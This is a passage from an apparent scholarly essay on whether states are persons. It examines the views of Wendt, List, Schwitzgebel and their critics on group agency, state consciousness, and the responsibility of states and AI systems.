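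Wendt finds this kind of relation in the work of two philosophers of collective action. Margaret Gilbert argues that members of a group need not share its intention but are jointly committed to it. They accept an obligation to act on it, others may hold them to account, and they can't withdraw unilaterally. A minister who votes against a war and then helps to plan it is committed in this way. John Searle holds that a collective intention exists only when people act on it, and that it rests on an almost biological sense that other people are candidates for cooperation. Both locate all the thinking in individual heads, so their accounts of group intentions don't require anything mysterious.

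Wendt's formulation needs to be amended, however. The same three ministers, with the same opinions, may go to war if the cabinet votes on the reasons for war and stay at peace if it votes on the war itself. Moen credits List and Pettit with the general point that groups whose members have identical attitudes can form different attitudes. The state's intentions must therefore supervene on its members and its procedures together. A physicalist can accept this, because procedures consist of what people have written down, agreed to and habitually do. But a reductionist can also accept it and say that the members and their rules explain everything.

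Wendt writes that supervenience alone justifies a realist view of state persons. That goes too far, because many things that supervene on people are not agents. A traffic jam supervenes on the cars in it, can last until every car has been replaced, and can even move backwards while all the cars move forwards, but it has no goals. Supervenience removes one reason for denying that states are agents. An argument that they are agents still has to rest on the success of theories about them, or on evidence that they meet conditions like List's.

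### Emergence and collective cognition

Wendt relied on supervenience in 1999, but by 2004 he preferred emergence, a view on which the whole also helps to make the parts what they are. This view draws on externalism, the thesis that what a person thinks depends partly on things outside the body. In a society without banks, nobody can believe that a cheque has bounced, whatever is happening in their brain. If individuals' thoughts depend on their society in this way, we cannot reduce the state to individuals, because they are not self-sufficient. Wendt grants that this doesn't make society a thinker, since a society can make thoughts possible without having any.

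To argue for group minds, Wendt draws on research on collective cognition, which studies thinking spread over several people and their tools. Edwin Hutchins studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship. Near land, some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another records them, and another draws the corresponding lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. The team works out the position, although no member does the whole calculation. Karin Knorr-Cetina studied physics experiments involving hundreds of people, in which nobody is in charge or knows every protocol. She concluded that the experiment itself replaces the individual as the knower. Ronald Giere would not go that far, but he agreed that the system was not reducible to its members.

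Wendt thinks states work similarly. Leaders don't know everything their states know, and no one has mastered all the tasks of a modern war, but states know how to wage one. If a mind is nothing but computation, as much of cognitive science assumes, then states have minds. He notes that critics challenge this assumption because it fails to explain consciousness.

Dividing knowledge among members is not enough to give a group a mind. Perhaps nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, including felling the tree, mining the graphite and mixing the paint. Markets still get pencils made, and a market is not an agent. The navigation team is a better candidate because its members combine their work into a single result that guides the ship. States combine what their members know only some of the time. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several American agencies held pieces of information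 about the hijackers that nobody put together. It would be odd to say either that the United States knew about the plot or that it knew nothing.

Emergence is also harder to reconcile with physicalism. If groups help to constitute the thoughts of individuals, the basic units of the social world may not be purely physical. Wendt considers it unsettled whether the two views are compatible, but his case for state agency doesn't depend on it, so readers who doubt that group minds exist can still accept the rest of his argument.

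### Who is in control?

Defenders of group agents often appeal to decisions that no member supports. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* treats such decisions, along with group beliefs that no member holds, as strong evidence that the group is an agent over and above its members. Moen disputes this inference. He argues that a group must control how its own attitudes are formed to be an agent, and that members can take that control away by voting strategically.

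If the two ministers who oppose the attack in the divided cabinet care mostly about the outcome, both can vote "no" on whether the threat is real and on whether force would work. The government will then stay at peace whether the cabinet votes on the reasons or on the attack itself. If they care more about the answers to those two questions, they can get their answers adopted by voting for an attack they don't believe in, and the government will attack under either procedure. In both cases the result depends on the ministers' priorities, not on the procedure that supposedly gave the group a mind of its own.

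Moen assumes that voters know how the others will vote. This is more plausible for three ministers in a room than for a state whose decisions pass through many offices over several years, and where most officials have little to gain from misreporting what they think. List and Pettit suggest ways to make members prefer sincerity, but Moen says they seem to admit that these can't be relied on. Even so, the government in the example ends up with consistent positions that an outsider could use to predict it. Strategic voting therefore weakens the claim that groups reason for themselves more than it weakens the case for modelling them as agents.

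### Spiegel's challenge

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that there are no group agents. She builds on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks early humans first evolved the ability to pursue a joint goal, such as hunting an antelope, with a partner, and later the ability to live by the conventions of a large culture whose members may never have met. On this reading, people who call Russia an aggressor are really describing individuals who have synchronised with one another in waging a war.

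Spiegel appeals to scientific realism, as Wendt does, but reaches the opposite conclusion because she thinks our best theory of human groups describes only individuals. She grants that treating a group as one agent is simpler, but compares this to describing a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than by the motion of every particle. That is easier too, yet the laws of thermodynamics reduce to those of statistical mechanics. She suggests that AI-assisted research may one day make it easier to describe groups in terms of their members. She also thinks List and Pettit assume the group mind they are trying to establish, because when members' votes are inconsistent, we could simply say that the members have failed to form a group view.

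The comparison with thermodynamics can also be used against the "as if" view, because temperature is still real when physicists explain it by the motion of molecules. Physics therefore gives little support to Wendt's and Spiegel's tendency to treat reducible things as convenient fictions. A state could be a real agent even if its members and rules fully explained everything it did. The "as if" view would then need an argument other than reducibility.

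Spiegel's alternative is also still mostly undeveloped. Tomasello's work helps explain why people cooperate, but not why one government attacks its neighbour and another negotiates. Spiegel also requires that all members of a group at least implicitly share the wish to belong to it, a condition that fits a hunting party better than a state with conscripts and separatists.

### AI systems as agents

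Because the rational-actor model also fits machines, Wendt concludes that intentionality is "substrate neutral", meaning that it doesn't depend on what a system is made of. His argument about states needs this conclusion, because a state is made of people, not neurons. So he can't use the fact that an AI system runs on computer chips to deny that it has intentions, though he could still deny that it is a full person.

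List develops the parallel and suggests that group agents are themselves a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social. Both kinds of system combine information from several sources, revise their beliefs, and need some consistency to function well. His three conditions for agency apply to both. A self-driving car meets them because it represents the road, has a destination, and uses that representation to steer towards it. It is therefore an agent in this thin sense, though no one would consider it a person.

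List acknowledges that a group's attitudes supervene on its members, while an AI system's attitudes don't supervene on those of any human being. Its designers cause it to have them, much as parents help to make their children who they are. The main obstacle to Wendt's view of states therefore hardly arises for a single AI system, because it has no members whose intentions could replace its own. If a sceptic could rule out its agency by reducing its goals to its weights and calculations, the same kind of reduction would rule out a human general's agency too. A list of every calculation would also help a forecaster about as little as a list of every neuron firing in the general's brain.

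The question about members also arises for an AI actor that consists of many copies of a model, since the copies may not share beliefs and goals. In an AI-run state, the state's intentions would supervene on AI systems as well as on people and procedures. Replacing the defence ministry's model could therefore change what the state intends without changing what any citizen thinks.

### Responsibility for what groups and AI systems do

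In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap, and argues that we could have avoided it by holding the company itself responsible. AI systems can create similar gaps. Even if a system's designers, owners and operators were all careful, it may still do something we would have blamed a human for.

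List recognises that wanting to fill a responsibility gap doesn't show that anyone can fill it. A hurricane, for example, is not responsible for the damage it does. He requires that a responsible agent can make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. A company can meet these conditions with the help of an ethics committee and a compliance department, and he sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on the liability. In 2021, he did not claim that any AI system could give and respond to moral reasons in the full sense. Many AI systems now discuss such reasons fluently, but it is harder to establish that the reasons govern what they do.

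*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a direct reply to List, objects to both parts of the proposal. A medical system that is not a moral agent might still diagnose patients more accurately than doctors, and banning it would lead to deaths. Transferring the liability is unfair because, by hypothesis, the people who receive it were not fully responsible for the harm. Some members of a company have at least accepted such a role, but an AI system is not made up of people as a company is. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate patients without blaming anyone. This is a good way to handle compensation, but it would not satisfy people who also want someone to be held responsible.

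Other critics doubt that the gaps are so common. Wood (2024), replying to a different article, argues that people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy "autonomous" weapons. Spiegel objects that punishing a group always means punishing individuals, and often the wrong ones. When American regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, the cost could have fallen on employees who knew nothing about the violations.

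List's proposal also assumes a regulator that can refuse permission. Under anarchy, an AI-run state would not need a licence from anyone. It could still owe reparations for an attack that an AI system had ordered, and its taxpayers would have to pay them whether or not they had any say in the attack. If a court also wanted to find a guilty individual, it could ask who had handed the decision to the system, but if AI had run the state for several decades, those people might no longer be alive.

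## Whether a state could be an organism or be conscious

If Wendt's argument about intentions succeeds, states pass the first of his three tests for being a person. A full person must also be an organism and be conscious, and these tests are harder to pass. Wendt treats the three tests as independent, so a state that passed only the first would still be a real agent.

Before the twentieth century, many leading political thinkers, including Kant and Hegel, thought of the state as an organism. The idea began as part of the liberal Enlightenment, but fascists later took it up, which helps explain why scholars of international relations now avoid it. Wendt returned to it after a critic, Iver Neumann, called him a dated Durkheimian, referring to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who had also compared societies to organisms.

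### Five features of organisms

Biologists have no agreed definition of life. One definition, used by NASA, requires the capacity for Darwinian evolution, which seems to exclude mules because they are sterile, even though they are alive. Wendt instead uses five features that biologists commonly find in organisms: individuality, organisation, homeostasis, autonomy and genetic reproduction.

Like an organism, a state is an individual with boundaries and a history of its own. But the parts of an organism die with it unless they are transplanted into another body, as a kidney can be. Citizens can outlive their state, as they did when Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, and a stateless person can go on living without joining another state.

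Wendt uses "organisation" to mean that the parts and the whole make each other what they are. A machine lacks this, because a piston is still a piston when it is taken out of the car, whereas a rat's leg dies when it is cut off. States fall between machines and organisms. A customs officer has that job only because there is a state, but she would still be somebody's sister if the state disappeared.

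States do better on homeostasis, the ability to resist decay. An organism maintains a boundary with its surroundings, and its internal structure directs its parts towards preserving it. States guard their borders and keep crime within tolerable limits, and some have lasted for hundreds of years. They are also autonomous, in that their response to information depends partly on their own characteristics. A report about a foreign virus may lie unread in a health ministry until someone presents the virus as a threat to national security. The same report might cause immediate alarm in a neighbouring state where people remember an epidemic.

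Wendt finds the clearest difference between states and organisms in genetic reproduction. He describes it as the creation of a new organism from the genes of two existing ones, which states don't do. Governments do copy one another's institutions, which he compares to cloning. His description is too narrow, though, since bacteria reproduce by dividing. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that nations do this as well. The United States split off from Great Britain, kept some of its traits, and nearly split again in the 1860s. But a new state inherits laws and habits this way, and its founders can discard them within a few years, which a bacterium can't do with its genes.

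### Superorganisms and group selection

Wendt concludes that states are not strictly organisms, because they consist of people who can live without them and because they don't reproduce genetically. At most they are superorganisms, collections of separate creatures that together have the functional organisation of an organism. The standard examples are colonies of ants, termites and bees. According to one book about honeybees, superorganisms are usually fixed in one place, homeostatic, well armed and populous, a description that also roughly fits states such as France.

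Natural selection explains why a bee's organs work for the good of the bee. To explain in the same way why bees work for the good of the hive, selection would have to favour some hives over others, which is called group selection. The traditional objection to group selection is that members who make sacrifices for the group leave fewer offspring than members who don't, so altruists should disappear over the generations.

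The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson led a revival of group selection in the 1980s and 1990s. In group selection, altruists can become a smaller share of every group and still become a larger share of the whole population. Suppose that each altruist has 1.7 offspring in a group made up mostly of altruists, where everyone benefits from their help, and 1.1 in a group with few altruists. The other members have slightly more offspring, 1.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second.

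| | Altruists before | Others before | Altruists after | Others after | Altruists' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 | 20 | 136 | 36 | falls from 80% to 79% |
| Group 2 | 20 | 80 | 22 | 96 | falls from 20% to 19% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 158 | 132 | rises from 50% to 54% |

The gain doesn't last if the two groups stay apart, because non-altruists keep spreading within each until no altruists are left. The groups have to break up and re-form so that altruists come together again, or groups without altruists have to die out quickly. Critics such as George Williams accepted that this could happen but doubted it happened often enough to matter. Many biologists also think kinship explains the hardest cases. A sterile worker bee, for example, passes on many of her genes by helping her mother raise more sisters. Defenders of group selection reply that an organism is a group of genes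 that survive or perish together, so it's unclear why selection should stop at that level.

Wendt thinks group selection among states "seems indisputable". His evidence is that states restrain competition among their citizens through policing and care for the sick, and that soldiers of prime reproductive age die in large numbers for the national interest. This shows that states suppress competition inside their borders, but it doesn't show that selection among states produced the suppression. Many of those soldiers were conscripts. And a state that loses a war usually loses territory or its government, while most of its people survive and have children. A tax system or a method of drafting soldiers may well spread because the states that use it win wars and other governments imitate them. That is a kind of selection, but it acts on institutions and doesn't require genetic change.

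A superorganism has no skin, so something else must hold it together. For states, Wendt says this is shared thought. People take part in a common story about their state, and practices such as guarding a frontier mark where the story stops. He borrows Hegel's term "thought organism" for this. The answer causes problems for his discussion of consciousness.

### Could a state feel anything?

A conscious being has experiences from its own point of view. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but experiences nothing. Wendt asks whether the fear that theorists attribute to states is more like a person's fear or a zombie's.

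He gives three reasons to consider the possibility that states are conscious. Talk of angry or humiliated states is useful, and a realist will want to know why. Some philosophers think that all organisms are conscious to some degree, and states resemble organisms. A conscious state might also have value in its own right. This last reason makes the answer matter more, but it doesn't make either answer more likely. The usefulness of emotional language is weak evidence, since the language would be just as useful if only the people in the state were angry.

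Wendt finds Erik Ringmar's theory the most promising. Ringmar argued in 1996 that even an individual's self is a story. People turn scattered experiences into the life of one "I", and there is no further self behind the story. States also have collective memories and stories about "us" and "them", so on this account a state can be a self too.

Wendt objects that having a story is different from experiencing it. Zombies, which by definition have no experiences, could tell stories about themselves, and animals that can't tell any presumably still feel pain. When people call a state angry, the anger anyone feels is spread among its members, whereas one person's experience is normally unified. Physicalists expect consciousness to depend on an organism's physical make-up. On Wendt's account, a superorganism owes its identity to thought, so its consciousness would need a non-physical basis. He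 concludes that if physicalism is true, states can't be conscious.

That conclusion is premature, because the people who share the thought are physical. Wendt relied on this when he argued that group intentions are compatible with physicalism. To rule out state consciousness, he needs to explain why physical parts can produce an experience inside a skull but not when they are spread over a continent.

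Wendt preferred to question physicalism itself, which can't yet explain even individual consciousness. In his 2015 book *Quantum Mind and Social Science*, he proposed that consciousness is a quantum phenomenon, present in some form throughout nature, and that people and societies are literally quantum systems. Many physicists doubt that the delicate quantum states this requires could last long enough in a warm brain to affect thought, and it is even harder to see how they could span a country. Simon Pratt observes in Duck of Minerva's *Awkward States* (2022) that the few international relations scholars who work with quantum ideas have mostly used the parts about indeterminacy and not Wendt's theory of mind.

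### Schwitzgebel's United States

Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people who accept physicalism, which he calls materialism, should think that the United States is probably conscious. He starts with two imaginary species. Supersquids have brains spread over a thousand detachable limbs that signal to one another by light, so a supersquid can still think as a single animal while its limbs hunt in different parts of the sea. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. They appreciate Shakespeare, though none of the insects knows anything about him. Both species can talk with us about their feelings. If consciousness comes from the way matter is organised, it would be prejudice to deny it to them because of the gaps between their parts.

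Consciousness does not require great intelligence either, since rabbits are presumably conscious. Schwitzgebel thinks the features materialists usually look for are complex information processing, flexible pursuit of goals and some self-monitoring. The United States has all of these. For example, its army finds ways around mountains, and its Census Bureau counts the population.

He also compares quantities. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye, and much of what people see is the work of other people. If only one part in 300 of this stimulation counts as communication between them, the total is

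3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

which matches the brain. Schwitzgebel accepts that sheer quantity is not enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious.

The argument relies on different evidence for different animals. We would believe that supersquids were conscious mainly because they told us about their experiences, and we believe it of rabbits mainly because their brains resemble ours. The United States doesn't have a brain like ours, and its official statements are about policies and statistics, not sensations. Schwitzgebel tries to connect the cases with "squidbits", simpler animals built like supersquids and about as clever as rabbits. But squidbits resemble supersquids in the way that rabbits resemble us, and the United States doesn't have a similar resemblance to anything that can describe its experiences.

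In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer tried to block the conclusion with a principle that would exclude such groups. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle looked ad hoc and might not exclude the groups that actually exist. He is not certain of his conclusion, and allows that he may only have challenged materialists to find a good criterion that excludes the United States, or given people a reason to distrust grand theories of mind.

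Adam Lerner's *What's it like to be a state?* (2021) brought the argument into international relations. Lerner adapts nine aspects of consciousness from the philosopher David Chalmers, including awareness, introspection and voluntary control, and finds a counterpart for each in the workings of a state. He adds that states seem to respond to felt qualities of experience in ways that no account of their individual members can capture. Yet he concludes that we may be unable to find out whether a state has a stream of experience, but that scholars can still gain from modelling it as conscious.

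In Lerner's model, world politics resembles a middle-school dance, where anxious, awkward participants stay close to their friends. He applies the model to research on ontological security, the need for a stable sense of self, which some scholars attribute to states as well as people. A state could then have an insecurity of its own, beyond the sum of its citizens' worries.

### List's reply from integrated information theory

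List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, distinguishes two senses of consciousness, awareness and experience. Awareness means having information available for use in reasoning and action. In this sense, the FBI can be aware of a fact, and a university can be asleep when its offices close for the vacation and it responds only to emergencies. Much of what Lerner finds in states, such as voluntary control, looks like awareness, so his list could be accurate without settling whether states feel anything.

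To reach a verdict about experience, List uses integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. It ties a system's level of consciousness to a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much its parts depend on one another. In a simplified version, we divide the system into parts A and B, fix the present state of A, set B at random, and ask how uncertain A's next state becomes:

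EI(B→A) = H(next state of A | present state of A)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. We do the same in the other direction and add the two results. Then we find the easiest way to divide the system, which is the division with the lowest sum relative to the size of its smaller part. Φ is the sum at that division.

Suppose two offices each have an alarm that is either on or off. If each office reverses its own alarm every hour and ignores the other, randomising one alarm has no effect on the other, and Φ is 0. If each office instead copies the other's alarm, randomising one makes the other's next state completely uncertain, which counts as 1 bit in each direction, so Φ is 2 bits.

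Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to produce consciousness, and its parts appear to be less integrated. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex of a conscious person, it sets off a complex, widespread response. As consciousness fades, the response becomes local or uniform.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in a state or a company:

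1. Large organisations divide into fairly self-contained units.
2. If random behaviour replaced half of a governing board, the other half would still function much as before, thanks to sensible colleagues and robust procedures.
3. Most of the information processing goes on inside individual people, and communication between them adds comparatively little.

List concludes that a state's Φ would fall far below that of a mouse's brain. He agrees with Schwitzgebel that the United States is integrated in the everyday sense, but thinks Φ does not measure that kind of integration.

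Tononi also holds that when one system sits inside another, only the level with the most integrated information is conscious. That would presumably be the individual citizen rather than the state. Schwitzgebel finds this rule hard to believe because it implies that if a complicated election ever integrated more information than a human brain, every voter would lose consciousness, and a single mail-in ballot might be enough to cause it.

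List's case is better without the rule, but his three reasons are still estimates. Nobody has calculated Φ for a state, and doing so would require a complete account of how each part affects the others. Human brains can also keep working after serious damage, which weakens the point about the half-random board. The theory itself is controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a possible system that would do only simple arithmetic yet have a very high Φ. List can accept this, because his argument requires only that a high Φ be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. A rival theory, global workspace theory, would be a bigger problem for him if it were correct. It links consciousness to a central exchange that collects information and sends it back out to the whole system, and a well-run cabinet office might qualify. List replies that this theory explains awareness but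 only assumes that experience comes with it.

### The 2022 symposium

Duck of Minerva's *Are States Conscious?* (2022) introduced a week of responses to Lerner. Patrick Jackson argued on the blog that the nine aspects are circular as a test. We can see voluntary control in an entity's behaviour only if we already regard it as something that makes decisions. He compared this to seeing someone smile, which we do because we already take them to be a human being. The same movement on an animatronic puppet would be only a movement. For Jackson, calling something conscious means deciding who counts as one of us, a moral matter that no evidence can settle.

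His point about circularity is strong for introspection but weaker for other items. An observer can test whether a government has access to information without first deciding that it has a mind. But Jackson also asks whether a conscious state would act any differently from one that wasn't. This question has no good answer in Lerner's pragmatic version of the argument, because a model of an anxious state that predicts well will do so whether or not the state feels anxious.

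In his Duck of Minerva post, Pratt made the related complaint that scholars who already write about states as though they had minds will continue to do so without Lerner's metaphysics, and that their critics will keep objecting. Brent Steele, who works on ontological security and admired Lerner's article, expected much the same in *State Consciousness and Ontological Security* (Duck of Minerva, 2022). He described the school dance as one metaphor replacing another.

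Lerner conceded a good deal in his reply, Duck of Minerva's *Conscious States in a World of Make Believe* (2022). He said he personally favours the "as if" conscious state, and had wanted to show how far other scholars' assumptions might commit them to the view that states are actually conscious. People talk about states as persons and conduct politics accordingly, and he thinks this practice deserves study whether or not states are conscious.

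### An AI system and Wendt's three tests

An AI system can pass the first of Wendt's tests, since robots are agents in List's thin sense. It is less like an organism than a state is, because engineers maintain its machines and its developer can pause it or run a thousand copies. An AI actor that repaired and defended its own data centres would come closer. Wendt doubted in 2004 that machines could be conscious, writing that they might one day be as smart as we are but seemed unlikely ever to feel it. Physicalism gives this view little support, because a computer is as physical as a brain, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason why a well-designed android would have to be an organism to be conscious. An AI system's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, since it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. On integrated information theory, whether it was conscious would depend on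 the physical circuits, so the same program might be conscious on one kind of computer and not on another.

### What turns on the answer

Explanations of war and bargaining don't require states to be alive or conscious, because a rational actor need not be either. But consciousness does matter for moral claims about states. List suggests that only a being capable of experience can matter morally for its own sake. He applies this to the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* (2010), which extended some free-speech rights to corporations. If corporations feel nothing, any rights they have must rest on the interests of people. By the same reasoning, a state's claim to survive would depend on what it does for its citizens and for others. If the United States did have experiences, its citizens could not treat a proposal to dissolve it purely as a question of their own convenience. Its interests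 still need not come first, just as most people who think rabbits are conscious don't think a rabbit's life outranks a person's.

Consciousness might also affect who can be held to account. *What it might be like to be a group agent* discusses Baddorf's argument that groups can't be accountable, because accountability requires a mind, a mind requires the capacity for consciousness, and groups can't be conscious. List and Pettit reject this conclusion and would hold companies responsible for the harm they do. On their view, a state that broke a treaty could owe compensation even if it felt nothing.

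In *Someone needs to stop these violent psychopaths!* (Duck of Minerva, 2022), Alexandria Innes argued that if states are conscious, their record of killing people to save themselves is the best possible argument for abolishing them. She was more worried that talk of conscious states would hide the victims, because a state can bleed only metaphorically. Lerner largely agreed with her about the violence. But he doubted that consciousness could explain why human beings deserve special moral standing, since states might turn out to be conscious too, and he wanted social scientists to look for a better reason.

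## The objection that state personhood is only metaphor or attribution

Many scholars accept that states exist but deny that they are persons. Their reasons differ, and a reply that works against one reason often fails against another.

### Structures through which people act

Reification is the mistake of treating an abstraction or a set of human practices as a thing that exists by itself. Colin Wight thinks Wendt comes close to making this mistake, although both agree that states are real. For Wight, a state is a set of institutions that gives people powers they would otherwise lack. A tax inspector can demand a company's accounts because of the office she holds, but she is the one who demands them. Franke and Roos (2010) report in *Actor, structure, process* that Wight treats all state activity as the activity of particular individuals in particular social contexts. Wendt had pointed to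 citizens' belief that they are one group, and Wight answered that individuals still hold that belief.

Franke and Roos agree with Wight and go further. They call states "structures of corporate practice", a category that also includes the European Union, Greenpeace and al-Qaeda. Such a structure is more than the sum of its members' dealings with one another, but it has no intentions and can't actively cause anything. They argue that only human beings act, because only they have bodies, reflect on themselves and are capable of abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. If an ally's ambassador suddenly stops returning calls, a ministry's rules can specify who must be told, but a person has to think of the possibility that the ally is negotiating with the enemy.

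This helps explain why politics is hard to predict, since the next person in an office may have an idea that the office gives no reason to expect. It is also the basis of their main complaint against Wendt. If the state itself learns, trusts and reflects, the people in it have nothing left to do, and the question of how people and structures affect each other disappears. Wendt himself brought that question into international relations in 1987.

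Franke and Roos also disagree with Wendt about policies that no member of a government wants. Wendt takes such a policy to be the group's intention, while they think it can be an unintended consequence of what many individuals did. Their explanation is right for a bank run, in which every depositor wants to save some money and nobody wants the bank to fail. It fits less well when a cabinet's voting rule commits it to a war that every minister opposes. Officials then draw up a budget for the war, and if the enemy blocks one road, the generals look for another, whereas depositors don't plan for the bank to fail. Wight would point out that individuals still do all the planning for the war. But the goal they plan for came from the voting rule.

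Defenders of state agency can also say that a state acts through its officials much as a woman signs a letter by moving her hand. She is still the one who signs it. But officials, unlike hands, make judgements of their own. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. A theorist who treats the Soviet Union as the only actor can't explain this decision, because it depended on Petrov's own judgement. Wight's objection is therefore a good reason to think that states are not the only agents in world politics, but a weaker reason to think that they are not agents at all.

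The qualities that Franke and Roos reserve for human beings also seem less distinctively human than they did in 2010. AI systems now propose hypotheses that nobody suggested to them, and they can find mistakes in their own reasoning. Anyone who still claims that only human beings act would have to argue mostly from the fact that humans have bodies, and explain why acting requires a body.

### Metaphors and stories

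Wendt holds that states have "a sense of Self", and that this self has the structure of a story. Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, warns against the accompanying picture of the state as a living body. He points out that corporate actors, unlike bodies, can divide, merge and interlock. East and West Germany merged in 1990, Sudan divided in 2011, and about twenty European states share a central bank. A theorist who pictures states as bodies will find such cases strange, although they are a normal part of politics.

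Wendt can accept most of this, since he concedes that states are not strictly organisms and an agent doesn't need a body. Division is a bigger problem for the idea that a state has its own identity. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, other governments accepted Russia as its continuation, and Russia kept the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council. If they had refused, it is unclear what fact about Russia's internal makeup would have shown they were wrong.

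Patrick Jackson thinks social practice makes all persons, including human ones. "Hegel's House, or 'People are states too'" (2004) reverses Wendt's slogan that states are people too. MacKay and Levin summarise Jackson's argument as the claim that people are socially constructed actors as much as states are. This undermines the objection that humans are the real persons and states are persons only by comparison with them. For example, a girl can't sign a binding contract the day before she legally becomes an adult, but she can the next day, because her society's practices, rather than a change in her brain, have made her someone who can.

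But the parallel is limited, because a Belgian woman would still exist, and would suffer, if everyone stopped treating her as a person, while Belgium would cease to exist if everyone stopped treating it as a state. Jackson's argument works well for deciding whose acts are whose, but less well for hunger or fear, which a human being can have without anyone's recognition.

In *Neither real nor fictitious but ‘as if real’*, the political scientist Colin Hay (2014) doubts that we need to decide whether the state exists. He starts from the fact that nobody can see or touch a state, so we can only infer its existence from other things. Some scholars reject the concept for that reason. Others, including scientific realists, reply that gravity is invisible too, and infer the state from what it appears to cause. Hay proposes that we keep the concept if referring to the state as if it were real helps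 us understand politics better.

Hay's view differs from the "as if" view about persons because he applies "as if" to the state's existence. Someone who holds the other view can believe that France exists and treat its personhood as only a useful model. Hay also distinguishes scholars' use of the concept of the state from its use by people in politics. When a pressure group takes a grievance to the state, the officials who respond believe that the state has authorised them. Their conduct has effects even if nothing corresponds to the idea of the state that they and the group share. In Hay's account, the state has no agency itself, but it creates settings in which people gain the authority to act in its name. Its unity is only partial, because some people and pressures unify its institutions while others divide them.

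Hay admits that it "will not quite do" to set aside the question of whether the state exists if we also say that it causes things. His view therefore suits a historian who wants a convenient way to organise events better than a theorist who claims that states cause wars. It also offers little guidance on when the concept will stop being useful, and a scholar would need to know that before applying it to a government run by machines.

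According to Franke and Roos, Jacob Schiff's 2008 article "'Real'? As if!" shows that he shares their unease with the choice Wendt offers between treating states as real persons and as convenient fictions, but, unlike them, he treats nonhuman things as responsible actors. Rejecting Wendt's choice therefore doesn't settle whether only people can act.

Katharina Höne (2014) offers perhaps the best version of the metaphor view. In *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, she argues that states are people only metaphorically and that agency belongs to human beings. But she thinks we can't understand the social world without metaphors, and that people who act on this one help keep the state in existence. A government that regards its neighbour as an old friend may leave their shared border undefended, and the neighbour may then behave like a friend. A scholar who ignored the metaphor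 would miss part of the explanation for how the two states behave.

A defender of Wendt can add that a word's metaphorical origin doesn't show that it refers to nothing. "Current" was a word for flowing water before physicists used it for electricity, and electric current is real. But physicists had to find out which features of water also apply to electricity. Electric current flows through a wire, for example, but doesn't leak out when someone cuts it. Among the features of persons, having goals applies fairly well to states, but being wounded does not, as Innes's complaint about metaphorical bleeding suggests.

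### Who gets the blame

Peter Lomas objects to personification on moral grounds. The sentence "Iraq invaded Kuwait" leaves out Saddam Hussein, who ordered the invasion, and every officer who carried it out. In *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics*, Lomas criticizes Wendt for neglecting normative criteria. He adds that a state would be suspect if it really were the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes. Nobody in such a state would ever refuse an order. The judges at Nuremberg had a similar concern in 1946, when they declared that men, not abstract entities, commit crimes against international law.

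Wendt answered in *How not to argue against state personhood* that states may not be persons, but that nothing Lomas wrote helps us decide. He is right that a belief can be both dangerous and true, but this doesn't help someone choosing how to describe an invasion. A better reply is that we can blame both a state and its officials. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. Ten years later another international court convicted the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić of genocide, and the ruling against Serbia did not protect him.

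Lomas's objection also depends on how personification affects the people who hear it. Dolan and McGraw (2007), in *Personifying the State*, ran the first systematic experiment on this. They varied whether a state was embodied as a leader, a parliament or a social group, and compared how participants formed attitudes towards it. They expected a leader to encourage "on-line" processing, in which people update a running opinion as new information arrives and need not remember the details. They expected a parliament to encourage memory-based processing, in which people form an opinion only when they need one, from whatever they can recall.

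The results supported both predictions. Participants formed stronger attitudes when a leader embodied the state than when a parliament did, while the results for social groups were inconsistent. A strong opinion may be hard to correct once someone has forgotten the reasons for it. If a newspaper reader distrusts a country partly because of a false report, a later correction may not help, because she no longer remembers that the report was one of her reasons. However, the experiment is limited as evidence about Wendt's view, because Dolan and McGraw use "personification" to mean linking a state with its most prominent politician, not attributing goals to the state itself.

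*The nation or the leader* (2025) compares news about international conflicts that names the nation with matching versions that name its leader. Readers formed worse impressions of Russians from the versions that named the nation. This supports Lomas, since the word "Russia" apparently led readers to think worse of millions of people who had not made the decision. But naming the leader doesn't entirely prevent readers from judging citizens. In the online experiment in *Tell me who is your leader*, news about a foreign leader's behaviour and character affected readers' impressions of the leader's citizens and their feelings about the country.

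### Acts that belong to the state

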